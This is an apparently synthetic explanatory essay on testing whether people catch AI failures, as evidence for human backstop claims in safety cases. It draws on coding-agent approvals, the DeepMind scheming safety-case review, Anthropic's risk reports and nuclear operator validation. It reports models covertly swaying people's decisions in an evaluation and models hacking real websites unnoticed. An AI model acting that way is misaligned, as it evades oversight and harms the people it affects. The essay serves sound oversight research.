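# Testing whether people catch AI failures: evidence for human backstop claims in safety cases

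## What a human backstop claim is

A safety case lays out an argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use for a particular purpose in a particular setting. A human backstop claim is a claim in a safety case that a person will notice an AI failure and stop it before it does harm. This person, called an overseer, may be a customer using a chatbot, a driver in a car that steers itself, or a clerk who approves what the software has drafted.

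Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, eight years after the fire at the Windscale reactor. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces their spread through other British industries, usually after a disaster: offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion, railways after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, and high-rise housing after the Grenfell Tower fire. The regulator sets a goal and the company has to show how it meets it, which suits technology that changes faster than the rules do. AI developers have recently adopted safety cases too. Habli and colleagues note that designers who automate part of a task have generally assumed that human oversight will contain much of the risk, and AI developers have carried on this assumption.

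### The parts of a safety case

In an invented example, a hospital uses an AI system to draft discharge letters. Each letter lists the medicines and doses a patient should take at home, and a doctor reads and signs it before it goes out. The hospital wants to show that at most 5 in every 1,000 letters sent to patients contain a dangerous dose. This is the top-level claim, and three smaller claims support it: that at most 40 in every 1,000 of the AI's drafts contain a dangerous dose, that doctors correct at least 35 of every 40 such drafts, and that no letter goes out without a signature. The claim about the doctors' corrections is the human backstop claim.

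The argument is the reasoning that joins the small claims to the large one. Here it is mostly subtraction (40 bad drafts less 35 corrections leaves 5), and it needs the claim about signatures because the subtraction doesn't apply to unsigned letters. Evidence, such as a pharmacist's check of 2,000 drafts or the hospital's log of signatures, supports the claims at the bottom. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) describe this structure as a tree, with evidence at the leaves and reasoning at every branch above. They want each step of reasoning to be as nearly deductive as possible, so that if the lower claims are true, the upper one follows. Evidence without an argument is not enough. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticize one published AI safety argument for offering evidence that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks without any reasoning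 to connect the evidence to that claim.

A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, trace defeaters to causes such as wrong assumptions, incomplete evidence and unforeseen interactions. If the pharmacist checked drafts from last year's version of the AI, the check may reveal little about this year's. Bloomfield and Rushby call this an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a claim that could still be true. If an audit finds 12 dangerous doses among 1,000 signed letters, that evidence is a rebutting defeater because it directly contradicts the top-level claim. The hospital must answer both kinds, either by showing that the doubt is mistaken or by changing the system or the argument. The burden of proof stays with the hospital. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases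 for frontier AI*, presume that a system is unsafe until a convincing argument shows otherwise.

### The user, the operator and the reviewer

Human backstop claims commonly take one of three forms: the user will notice, the operator will take over, or the reviewer will reject.

Many chatbots tell users in small print to check important answers. Counting that notice as a safeguard means claiming that users will notice when an answer is wrong. A traveller who asks a chatbot whether she needs a visa to change planes is then the overseer of its answer, but she is badly placed to judge it because she asked about something she did not know. Links to sources may not help her much. *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) describes how retrieved documents lend an answer authority even where the cited passages do not support it. Nobody has trained her for the task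 either. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that requires designated and trained people. By that definition, most chatbot users are not overseers, even if a safety case assumes they are.

A driver who lets a car steer itself along a motorway is an operator, and the claim is that he will take over when the car gets into trouble. Uber relied on such a claim in 2018, when it tested self-driving cars in Arizona with a backup driver at the wheel. One of the cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a street in Tempe. According to preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board, the US accident investigator, reported in Fortune (2018), the software determined 1.3 seconds before impact that the car needed emergency braking. To reduce erratic behaviour, Uber had disabled the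 car's factory-fitted emergency brake whenever the computer was driving. It counted on the driver to act, but the system could not alert the driver. According to the Los Angeles Times (2018), a video showed the driver looking down just before the collision; the driver began to steer less than a second before impact and braked only after it. Gaube and colleagues call this kind of intervention handover, and say it depends on the operator already knowing what is going on.

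A reviewer sees an output or a proposed action before it takes effect and can refuse it. Coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, often ask for this approval. In the documentation for its agent Claude Code, Anthropic tells users that they are "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". That sentence assigns a duty but includes no figure for how often users succeed in it. The duty has two parts, reviewing the code and approving the actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, separates them because an action may have effects that never appear in the code.

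Users can also approve an agent's actions with little idea of what they will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and finds that user review played a part in 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had switched on automatic approval, so nobody reviewed the action. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without showing what it would do to the files. For example, a developer asked to approve "python3 setup.py" isn't shown what the script will do.

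### Catches, misses and false alarms

Every letter in the hospital example falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the draft was dangerous and what the doctor did with it. These are invented counts for 1,000 letters from one ward.

| | Draft has a dangerous dose | Draft is acceptable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor rejects or corrects it | 10 (catches) | 50 (false alarms) | 60 |
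| Doctor signs it unchanged | 30 (misses) | 910 | 940 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

The catch rate is the share of failures that overseers stop in time, which here is 10 of 40, or 25%. The other 30 are misses. An intervention that comes too late still counts as a miss, as it did when Uber's driver braked. A false alarm is an intervention against an acceptable output or action, and this ward has 50. The override rate is the share of all outputs, good and bad, that overseers reject or change, which here is 60 in 1,000, or 6%.

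False alarms need to be counted too, because an overseer can easily achieve a high catch rate by raising many of them. A doctor who rejected every draft would catch all 40 dangerous doses, but would also raise 960 false alarms and make the AI useless. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the overseer gathers cues until they seem to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker cues will catch more failures but also interrupt more good work.

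In a second ward, doctors also change 60 of every 1,000 drafts, but 36 of the 60 contain dangerous doses and 24 are acceptable. The override rate is again 6%. The catch rate is 90%, and 4 dangerous letters go out, compared with 30 in the first ward. Only the second ward is within the hospital's limit of 5, and a manager who looked only at override rates could not tell the two apart. Kasneci and Kasneci make the same point about approvals: a reviewer who passes nearly everything unchanged may have a very good AI system or may not really be checking its output.

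### Why "a human reviews it" is not enough

In both wards, a doctor reviews and signs every letter. That describes a procedure, but the safety case needs a result. According to Buhl and colleagues, a safety case has to be about outcomes, so a statement that the developer tested the system with the best available techniques does not qualify, because it is about process.

Bloomfield and Rushby supply a way to see what the signature log is worth. Good evidence, on their account, has to discriminate between a claim and its opposite. So one asks how probable the evidence e would be if the claim c were true, and how probable it would be if c were false. One measure they discuss, due to Kemeny and Oppenheim, compares the two:

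(P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

The value is positive for strong evidence, near zero for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim. Let c be the claim that doctors correct at least 35 of every 40 dangerous drafts, and let e be a complete log of signatures. Doctors sign the letters whether or not they catch the errors, so the probability of e is about 1 whether c is true or false, and the measure is about 0. The same log is good evidence that no letter leaves unsigned. Suppose instead that the hospital ran a test with known errors, which doctors would pass with probability 0.8 if c were true and 0.05 if it were false. A pass would score (0.8 − 0.05) / (0.8 + 0.05), or about 0.88. These probabilities are invented, and Bloomfield and Rushby mostly advise against assigning exact ones, but rough judgement is enough to show that passing the test is much stronger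 evidence for c than the log of signatures.

To catch and correct a dangerous dose when reading the letter, the doctor must have the relevant facts on the screen (the patient's kidney function, perhaps), notice the dose, recognise that it is dangerous, and have the authority and time to change it before the patient goes home. These conditions are adapted from Gaube and colleagues. If any of them fails, the signature will look the same as if all had been met. Kasneci and Kasneci call an arrangement "fictional human oversight" when a reviewer is formally present but lacks the practical capacity for independent judgement.

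### What happens when the claim is false

Suppose the hospital extends the AI to every ward because of the signature log, and every ward has the same results as the one in the table. Thirty dangerous letters in every 1,000 now reach patients, six times the limit. An auditor who compares the 1,000 drafts on file with the 1,000 signatures finds nothing wrong. The false claim may also have left the hospital without another safeguard, because managers who believe that doctors catch the errors have less reason to pay for an automatic dose check.

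Safety engineers know this failure well. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that serve only to rubber-stamp a decision. Habli and colleagues note that the official review of the 2006 loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan drew attention to the same danger.

Even moderate doubt about the overseer lowers confidence in the whole safety case. If a hospital is only 50% confident that its doctors will catch an AI's failures, it can be at most 50% confident in an argument that depends on them doing so. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) worked through a fragment of an AI safety case with seven components that all had to hold. They needed 99.3% confidence in each component to be 95% confident in the conclusion.

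A published AI safety case has already faced this objection. Google DeepMind argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. It argued in part that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled human employees from doing severe damage, so an AI under comparable oversight would need the stealth of a top human to do it. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) said the argument depended on that oversight assumption and called its baseline "asserted, not demonstrated". They found no account of who the human reviewers were, who could approve what, or how quickly anyone could step in. They also cited Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost over $460 million in 2012 after it released faulty software that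 sent more than four million orders to market within 45 minutes. That damage occurred under ordinary oversight without anyone using stealth. Barrett and colleagues did not try to show that severe harm would follow from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they could not tell whether DeepMind had used the document for a deployment decision or meant it as research. Still, an argument that depends this heavily on human oversight needs evidence that the oversight works.

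The nuclear industry has long asked for such evidence. Its analysts call a human action a "credited action" when a safety analysis relies on it. A report published by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) calls for convincing demonstration of "human-based safety claims". Under ONR guidance, a safety case should substantiate its claims about human action in proportion to the risk reduction claimed. By that principle, the hospital that expects its doctors to remove 35 of every 40 dangerous doses should provide much better evidence than one that expects them to remove 5.

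### Three kinds of evidence

Kasneci and Kasneci urge organisations to test explicitly how well people can review, rather than merely claim that human review takes place. Evidence can come from user studies, errors planted in real work and field records.

Before a system goes into service, testers can run a user study in which they give people realistic tasks that contain known failures. Because they control the conditions, they can find out what makes people catch more or fewer of those failures. Testers can also plant known errors in real work to measure how often the actual overseers catch them under their normal workload. Field records, such as override logs and reports of incidents and near misses, can show which failures the system produces in use, including kinds that testers didn't think to plant.

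Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports two of these sources for Claude Code: a user study in which paid testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and field records in which users approved 97% of permission prompts. The approval rate is not enough to calculate the catch rate, because it does not measure how many of the approved commands were dangerous.

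## Writing the claim so that a test can refute it

The statement "developers review the agent's commands before they run" includes no catch rate, so the 13.6% catch rate in Anthropic's user study does not contradict it. A defender could also reply that real developers know their own projects better than paid testers do, and nothing in the statement would settle the argument.

A claim becomes testable when its authors say in advance what result would count against it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers state what evidence would overturn their conclusion and which changes to the model or its deployment would invalidate it.

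### What the claim has to fix

Suppose a company's developers use a coding agent that asks for approval before it acts. The numbers here are invented. The company has 1,000 developers, who together receive 1,000,000 approval prompts a month. Twenty of those prompts are for dangerous actions, and the company can tolerate developers approving one of the 20. Its draft safety case says that "a developer reviews every action". To make that claim testable, the company has to answer seven questions.

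| Question | Answer in the example |
|---|---|
| Which failures? | Actions that would destroy or expose company data, or break a live service, when the developer asked for nothing of the kind |
| Which people? | All 1,000 developers who use the agent, including new ones |
| What do they see? | The command, the agent's explanation and a list of the files it would change |
| How long do they have? | No fixed limit, because the agent waits for an answer |
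| At what workload? | About 50 prompts per developer per working day, on top of other work |
| With what authority? | Any developer can refuse an action or stop the agent without asking anyone |
| What catch rate? | At least 95% of dangerous actions, with false alarms on at most 1% of acceptable ones |

Each answer rules out a way of passing the test too easily. If the claim did not say which failures it covers, a tester could use only blatant ones. If it did not say which people it covers, the company could send its security team. If it did not limit false alarms, a developer who refused every action would pass. Even at a false alarm rate of 1%, developers would turn down about 10,000 acceptable actions a month to stop 19 dangerous ones.

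The answers about time and workload also have to be compatible. If reviewing a prompt properly takes 30 seconds, reviewing a million prompts a month takes about 8,300 hours, the full-time work of roughly 50 people. A company that has not set aside that time can reject its own claim before running any test. Kasneci and Kasneci recommend minimum review budgets for safety-critical decisions, and suggest tracking the average review time per case.

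Workload includes how often prompts are dangerous. Here, one prompt in 50,000 is dangerous, so the average developer sees one about every four years. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A study in which one prompt in ten is dangerous would therefore test an easier claim than the company's.

Writing the answers down can expose problems by itself. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for documenting who oversees an AI system, what signals they receive, what they may do and when. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, two people were formally responsible for oversight, and filling in their roles and decision thresholds showed that each might leave it to the other.

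### How high the catch rate must be

The required catch rate follows from the harm the company can tolerate. Let D be the number of dangerous actions the agent proposes in a month, T the number that may get through on average, and c the catch rate. Overseers miss D × (1 − c) actions, and this must not exceed T, so

c ≥ 1 − T/D

With D = 20 and T = 1, the catch rate must be at least 1 − 1/20, or 95%.

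T also needs a justification. If the company can absorb losses of £50,000 a month, and a dangerous action that gets through costs £50,000 on average, then T is 1. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case want developers to publish targets of this kind, such as a maximum tolerable probability of harm per deployment period, and to link each target to the severity of the hazard.

T is an average here. If the catch rate is exactly 95% and each dangerous action has the same independent chance of getting through, two or more would get through in about 26% of months. A company that wanted at most one to get through per month, in 19 months out of 20, would need a catch rate of about 98.2%. Either limit is defensible, but the company has to state in the claim which one it is using. This example uses the average, so the required catch rate is 95%.

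D is harder to establish than T, because a dangerous action that nobody noticed may leave no record. If D were actually 40 a month, the company would need a catch rate of 97.5%. If developers gave the agent ten times as much work and it made dangerous proposals at the same rate, D would rise to 200 and the required catch rate to 99.5%. That rate would also be harder to achieve, because each developer would then be answering 500 prompts a day.

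The company can also lower the required catch rate by reducing the number of dangerous actions that reach people. An automatic filter that removed half of these actions before they became prompts would cut D to 10 and the required catch rate to 90%. The filter would not make people better at reviewing, and might make them a little worse because dangerous prompts would be rarer.

### Six steps to one catch

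A catch is the last of several events, and all of them have to happen. In the example:

1. The action reaches the developer as a prompt (R).
2. The developer notices that something about it is unusual (N).
3. The developer understands that it is dangerous (U).
4. The developer acts, by refusing it or stopping the agent (A).
5. The refusal comes in time (T).
6. The refusal works, so the damage does not occur (W).

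These steps follow the preconditions that Gaube and colleagues set out for monitoring and intervention, with timing as a step of its own. The catch rate is the product of the six probabilities, each of them conditional on the steps before it:

P(catch) = P(R) × P(N | R) × P(U | R, N) × P(A | R, N, U) × P(T | R, N, U, A) × P(W | R, N, U, A, T)

If every step succeeds 95% of the time, the product is 0.95 to the sixth power, or about 74%. The company would then let through about five dangerous actions a month instead of one, even though the result for any single step would look reassuring. To reach 95% overall, six equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 99.1% of the time.

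The conditions in the formula matter. Suppose half of all dangerous actions are obvious, and developers always notice and understand them. The other half are subtle, and developers notice 40% of those and understand 40% of the ones they notice. Developers then both notice and understand 58% of all dangerous actions, with the obvious half contributing 50 points and the subtle half 8. A tester who measured noticing on all the actions (70%), then pointed out the problem in all of them and measured understanding (again 70%), would multiply the two and get 49%. Measuring understanding only among the actions that developers had noticed for themselves would give the correct 58%.

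A product of probabilities can never exceed its smallest factor, so testers can often refute a claim easily by measuring a single step. If the company's logs show that 10% of dangerous actions ran under automatic approval, then P(R) is at most 90% and the 95% claim is false, whatever a user study might find about the developers. A good result on one step proves much less. For example, training every developer to recognise a dangerous command on a slide improves understanding, but it doesn't help when a developer approves a prompt without reading it.

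Some steps depend more on design than on people. An agent that waits for an answer makes the fifth step nearly certain, as long as nothing takes effect before the answer arrives. A self-driving car cannot wait, so a claim about its backup driver has to state a time limit in seconds.

### DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind extends an argument about human employees to AI. The argument starts from the premise that "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". No test can refute this premise as worded, because the paper doesn't precisely define "default oversight" or "severe harm".

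Two incidents show why the second omission matters. Knight Capital lost more than $460 million, and in July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* uses both as counterexamples, but it had to supply its own definition of severe harm, which for financial losses starts at $1 billion. By that definition, only the CrowdStrike failure refutes the premise. DeepMind had elsewhere described severe harm as incidents that "significantly harm humanity", and one could argue that neither failure fits that description.

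The reviewers' objection to "default oversight" begins the second of their three counter-cases, which are structured arguments that a safety case has not established its conclusion. They found that DeepMind's safety case lacked escalation paths and arrangements for shutting a system down, as well as details about the people overseeing the AI and their powers. DeepMind was equally vague about "internal deployment". It did not say which tasks the AI would do, with what tools and how much autonomy, or how many copies would run at once. The phrase could mean a few research teams or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees.

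The remaining objections concern the step from people to AI. Even if ordinary oversight did contain human employees, it may not contain AI systems, which work faster, can produce more than anyone can review, and may repeat one flaw across many copies. Companies have a financial reason to review AI less closely, and people tend to relax as their trust grows. If AI also helps to write the monitoring software, the oversight is no longer independent of the AI. DeepMind had raised several of these doubts itself. According to the reviewers, models in one of DeepMind's own evaluations swayed people's decisions without detection 35% to 56% of the time. The task was artificial, but it measured people overseeing AI, which the historical record of human employees does not.

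One remedy the reviewers suggest is to limit the claim to a specific environment with specific oversight mechanisms, and to treat the safety case as inapplicable wherever those mechanisms are missing. A version along those lines, with invented details, might read:

> Gemini 2.5 Pro works as a coding agent on one named production system. Before release, the engineers responsible for that system reject at least 99.99% of the changes it submits that could cause a loss of more than $1 billion, including changes it has tried to disguise. Each engineer reviews at most 20 changes a day, sees the full change, its test results and the agent's log, and can halt any release.

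This version does not mention human employees, so it no longer depends on the analogy. One careful trial in which engineers approved several such changes would be enough to refute it.

The 99.99% figure comes from the same formula as before. If the agent submitted ten such changes a year and society would accept one getting through every thousand years, then T/D is 0.001/10, or one in 10,000. Demonstrating a miss rate that low would take far more trials than anyone could realistically run with human reviewers, so DeepMind would have to rely on other safeguards too. If an automatic check stopped 99% of the changes that the engineers missed, the engineers would need to catch only 99%. That is still a lot to expect from code review, which is a reason to keep such an agent away from systems where one change could do so much damage.

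### Anthropic's review of commands

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the company's own use of its model Claude Opus 4.6 and describes several human checks. Claude Code usually shows employees a command before running it, unless they have already allowed that type of command. People must review code before it enters a shared codebase. Staff also report behaviour that surprises or worries them.

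Anthropic writes that the first of these, the review of commands, "appears to be weak", probably because almost all reviews turn up nothing malicious and users stop being careful. This is what we would expect from the prevalence effect. Most users also let code changes and simple commands through automatically. In terms of the six steps, automatic approval lowers the chance that an action reaches a person, and low caution lowers the chance that the person notices anything wrong.

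"Weak" is an honest description, but it cannot be compared with a required catch rate. Anthropic did have figures for the AI supervisor that monitors Claude Code alongside its employees. In a pilot evaluation, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 simulated attack scenarios, and between 98% and 100% in three smaller sets. Those figures apply only to actions it examined. For most employees, it ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands, and when it ran, it also reviewed earlier actions in the session. A catch rate has to be measured end to end, for software as well as for people, and Anthropic says it did not evaluate its automatic monitors that way.

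A testable claim about the commands could read:

> In at least a fraction 1 − T/D of the cases where Claude Opus 4.6 proposes a command that would damage Anthropic's systems or leak its data, the employee using the model refuses the command before it runs. The claim covers all employees at their normal workload. A dangerous command that runs under automatic approval counts as a miss.

Anthropic would have to supply D and T. Its own description suggests that the claim would fail at a figure close to the running example's 95%. Failure would mean that the review of commands deserves little credit as one of the layers. It would not overturn the February report, which says that no single safeguard gives very strong assurance on its own and also relies on evidence about the model's goals and the limits of its abilities.

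The other two human checks need separate claims, partly because they work on different timescales. Anthropic argues that most routes to a catastrophe would take at least a few days to become irreversible. An employee who reports strange behaviour on Tuesday may therefore be in time to stop something that began on Monday, but not to save a database that the agent deleted on Monday. The company says it put "only modest effort" into evaluating how reliable these reports are. Code review covers the large majority of nontrivial code used directly in model development or infrastructure, but only some research code. A claim about sabotaged research would have to count the unreviewed research code as never reaching a reviewer.

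In its next full risk report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The argument had also become easier to test. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the report divides each risk into the probability that misalignment occurs, the harm to expect if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. A measured catch rate would be direct evidence about the last factor. Anthropic argues that this fraction is small because a model trying to cause serious harm would need many attempts, and monitoring would detect at least one. Mowshowitz doubts this, because Anthropic's models had hacked real websites in three incidents during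 an evaluation and the company noticed only when it later reviewed its records.

A bigger change for the February claim came from how Anthropic's staff worked. That summer, members of the Claude Code team told the software developer Simon Willison that "almost every single person" at the company used auto mode, he reported on his weblog. In auto mode, a software check allows actions it judges safe and blocks those it judges risky, without asking the user to approve each one. For these employees, the first of the six factors is close to zero, and so is the catch rate of command review, however careful they are. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* adds that the company has extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Offline monitoring examines actions after they have run, so a person who acts on its alerts can prevent only harm that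 is slow to arrive.

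## How nuclear and aviation regulators test claims about operators

Reactor designers and aircraft makers have long relied on people to handle certain equipment failures, so their regulators have had to decide what to accept as evidence that people will do so. The nuclear procedure is more fully developed, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes it for its reviewers in its *Standard Review Plan* (2016). An applicant should show that operators can perform each credited action reliably in the time available, and that they will keep this ability for as long as the safety analysis depends on it. The plan is guidance, so an applicant may use another method if it can justify doing so.

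The applicant analyses the times involved, checks the analysis with simple trials, and then tests whole crews in a simulator. Monitoring continues after the plant starts up.

### Listing the credited actions

The list of actions comes from three analyses that the applicant needs anyway. The first works out how the plant would behave in a set of postulated accidents, and the second examines what would happen if the digital protection system failed. The third is a probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely different accidents are and includes estimates of human error. If any of these analyses relies on an operator action, that action goes on the list, and reviewers check that the human factors part of the application covers it.

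Earlier guidance focused on human actions identified in the risk assessment. The NRC widened it after experience showed that other analyses also relied on human actions. Replacing an automatic action with a manual one can also require a review, even if the equipment change is small.

The list then shapes the rest of the design. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model* divides a review into twelve elements, including staffing, control room displays, procedures, training and validation. The third revision dates from 2012, and NRC staff still used it in a design review whose audit plan they issued in March 2023.

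### Time available and time required

For each action, the applicant compares the time available with the time required. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, the NRC's 2007 guide to operator actions during fires, defines the time available as the time from the cue for the action to the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts. The time required covers everything the operator has to do, including working out what is wrong, fetching tools, walking to the equipment and checking that the action worked.

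The guide also separates feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew completes it within the available time once in three attempts. To call it reliable, the applicant has to show that different crews succeed at a high rate under somewhat varying conditions.

Engineers calculate the time available from the physics of the plant. Analysts estimate the time required by listing the steps, such as acknowledging an alarm, finding the procedure, checking a valve and starting a pump, and estimating how long each takes. They may use interviews, past events, mock-ups or computer models of human behaviour. They may also ask experts, although the NRC warns that expert estimates are prone to bias and that their uncertainty is hard to quantify. The analysis must assume the smallest crew the plant's rules allow, and only the alarms and controls that would still work during the accident.

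The difference between the two times is the margin. One method the NRC accepts is to make the margin as long as the longest time needed to recover from any single credible operator error. If the margin is under 30 minutes, NRC staff look more closely and expect at least two methods of checking the estimate.

The same arithmetic works for an AI agent. The coding agent in the running example sets no deadline, but suppose another agent works unattended. It waits 10 minutes before any irreversible action, such as deleting a database, then goes ahead unless someone stops it. Suppose also that the person on duty needs 4 minutes to notice the alert, 3 to understand what the agent is about to do and 1 to stop it. The time required is then 8 minutes, which leaves a margin of 2 minutes.

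Whether 2 minutes is enough depends on what the person might get wrong. Suppose the credible mistake that wastes the most time is opening the wrong agent's log, which adds 3 minutes. The person would then need 11 minutes, one more than the hold allows. The company could lengthen the hold to 12 minutes, or link to the correct log in the alert to make the mistake unlikely.

The time left to respond also depends on when the alert goes out. If it goes out 3 minutes after the hold begins, only 7 minutes remain, and the person needs 8. The estimate of 4 minutes for noticing also holds only if someone is there to see the alert. A nuclear control room always has an operator on duty, but the person who receives an agent's alerts may be away from their desk.

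### Checking the estimate before the full test

A failed simulator test late in a project can force an expensive redesign, so the NRC recommends a preliminary validation for new designs and complex changes. Operators, engineers and human factors specialists talk through the steps at a table, walk through them on a mock-up or try them on a partial simulator. The people who made the original estimate should not be on this team, because outsiders are more likely to find undocumented assumptions.

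If the check goes badly, the applicant has to change the design. If the applicant cannot find a manual action that works, the NRC advises it to consider automation. The same advice applies after a failure in the full test.

### Why regulators test the whole system

Integrated system validation tests real crews, equipment and procedures together in realistic scenarios, against criteria set in advance. O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues (1997) explain the rationale in *Integrated System Validation*, a report for the NRC. They argue that a complex system can fail through interactions between components that each work as intended, so it isn't enough to show that the components are reliable, which is how engineers used to validate systems.

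The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, shows how this can happen. A relief valve stuck open and the reactor lost cooling water. As the pressure fell, water in the reactor turned to steam and pushed other water into a tank called the pressuriser. The tank's gauge showed a high level, so the operators concluded that the reactor had too much water when it had too little. A test of the gauge alone would not have revealed this problem. An operator later testified that the instruments suited the accidents the designers had anticipated but could mislead people in others.

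A simulator test cannot prove that a crew will always cope. O'Hara and colleagues compare validation to testing a scientific theory, which can survive attempts to refute it but can never be proved. As in a safety case, they start by assuming that performance is unacceptable. If they assumed it was acceptable, a small or careless test would favour the applicant, because it would be less likely to find problems.

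### Choosing the scenarios

Nobody can test every situation a plant might face, so testers take a sample. O'Hara and colleagues want the sample to vary in the condition of the plant, the work people have to do, and the circumstances that make human error more likely.

Plant conditions include normal start-up and shutdown, failed instruments, blank displays, loss of power, broken pipes, and some serious accidents that the plant was not designed to withstand. The tasks should include every human action important to risk, and should range from following a written procedure to diagnosing a fault that no procedure describes well.

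Difficult circumstances include fatigue, noise, and abrupt changes in workload, such as when a crew faces a burst of alarms after hours with little to do. Testers should also include situations designed to provoke mistakes, to see whether people can recover from them.

Testers can easily choose scenarios that favour the system. O'Hara and colleagues warn against over-representing scenarios that can only end well, are easy to stage, or resemble textbook accidents. For each scenario, the testers write down the starting conditions, when each fault occurs, what data to collect and when to stop. They also script the replies of anyone the crew might telephone, so that no crew gets more help than another.

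### Choosing the crews

Participants should be the people who will do the work. At an existing plant, the NRC expects all crews to take part, and licensed operators to hold a current licence for the plant's reactor. For a new type of reactor with no licensed operators yet, the applicant may use people who hold or have held a licence for a broadly similar reactor.

O'Hara and colleagues say the sample should reflect the range of skill, experience and age among future operators. They would exclude members of the design organisation, participants in earlier evaluations, and crews chosen because they are good. Engineers and instructors are poor substitutes because they may know things about the system that ordinary operators do not. The crews should train until their performance is stable, but not on the test scenarios.

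The number of crews to test is a matter of judgement. O'Hara and colleagues doubt that standard sample-size formulas will be usable in most validations, because crews are expensive to train and hard to release from work. More crews are needed when people's performance varies widely, and fewer when the plant is so automated that their actions have little effect on it.

With so few crews, random assignment does not reliably prevent a weak crew from getting the easy scenarios and a strong crew from getting the hard ones. Both may then succeed, although the weak crew would have failed the hard scenarios. It is better to give each crew a similar mix and vary the order. For example, three crews could take three scenarios in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Each scenario then appears once in each position, so practice or tiredness does not affect the same scenario every time.

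### Setting the pass criteria

Testers set the criteria for success before the test. Some criteria come from engineering limits, such as the minutes available before a tank runs dry. Where no such limit exists, testers can compare the new system with one already accepted as safe, with norms from many earlier evaluations, or with a standard set by experts. For example, they might accept a workload no higher than operators report at an existing plant with a good record.

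The NRC has two criteria for the timing of credited actions. The average time across crews must not exceed the estimate from the analysis, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available.

In the example of the 10-minute hold, the estimate was 8 minutes and the margin was 2. Suppose five people try to stop the agent and take 5, 6, 6, 7 and 9 minutes. Their average of 6.6 minutes meets the first criterion, and all five stop the agent before the deadline. The test still fails, because the slowest time plus the margin is 11 minutes, which is longer than the hold. Testers who checked only the average would overlook the slowest person, who might miss the deadline on a worse day.

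Testers also measure more than whether the plant stayed safe. Skilled operators can make up for a bad design by working very hard, and a crew that barely coped may fail next time. O'Hara and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the crew's errors, workload and understanding of the plant's condition. The plant's own data might not show that a crew misread the reactor's condition while keeping it safe.

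They group the ways a test can mislead under four kinds of validity:

| Kind of validity | What it requires | Example of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| System representation | The simulator, people and scenarios resemble the real ones | Only senior operators take part |
| Performance representation | The measures cover what matters for safety | Testers measure the plant but not the crew's workload |
| Test design | The conduct of the test does not distort the result | The system's designers run the test and give unintended hints |
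| Statistical conclusion | The results support a prediction about real operation | Crews pass by a narrow margin in a small test |

### NuScale's control room tests

NuScale, an American company that designs small reactors, wanted six licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. The NRC's staffing rules did not provide for more than two reactors per control room and required a licensed operator at the controls of each fuelled reactor, so NuScale had to show that a much smaller crew could cope.

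NuScale tested the staffing plan in a simulator in August 2016. According to Nuclear Engineering International, two crews each completed three scenarios over two weeks. NuScale chose events that combined a high workload with a large potential effect on safety. The NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, a chapter of the agency's safety evaluation, records that the scenarios included simultaneous emergencies at several reactors. NRC staff watched one of the two weeks. They saw the operators complete every task and maintain adequate awareness of the plant, with a workload that appeared manageable. When power rose unexpectedly at one reactor, the operators identified the change within seconds of it appearing on the display.

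NuScale (2020) then ran a full integrated system validation with 12 scenarios and three crews trained much like candidates for an operator's licence. The tests lasted seven weeks, and NRC staff observed for two of them. NuScale recorded some problems with the design for further analysis, but the staff saw none that led operators into significant errors. The staff concluded that the results supported both the control room design and the six-person crew.

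NuScale later proposed a crew of three with no separate shift technical adviser, an engineering role the NRC introduced after Three Mile Island. The proposal required new simulator tests under demanding conditions. The NRC accepted the smaller crew in May 2021, subject to conditions, in an evaluation reprinted by NuScale (2021).

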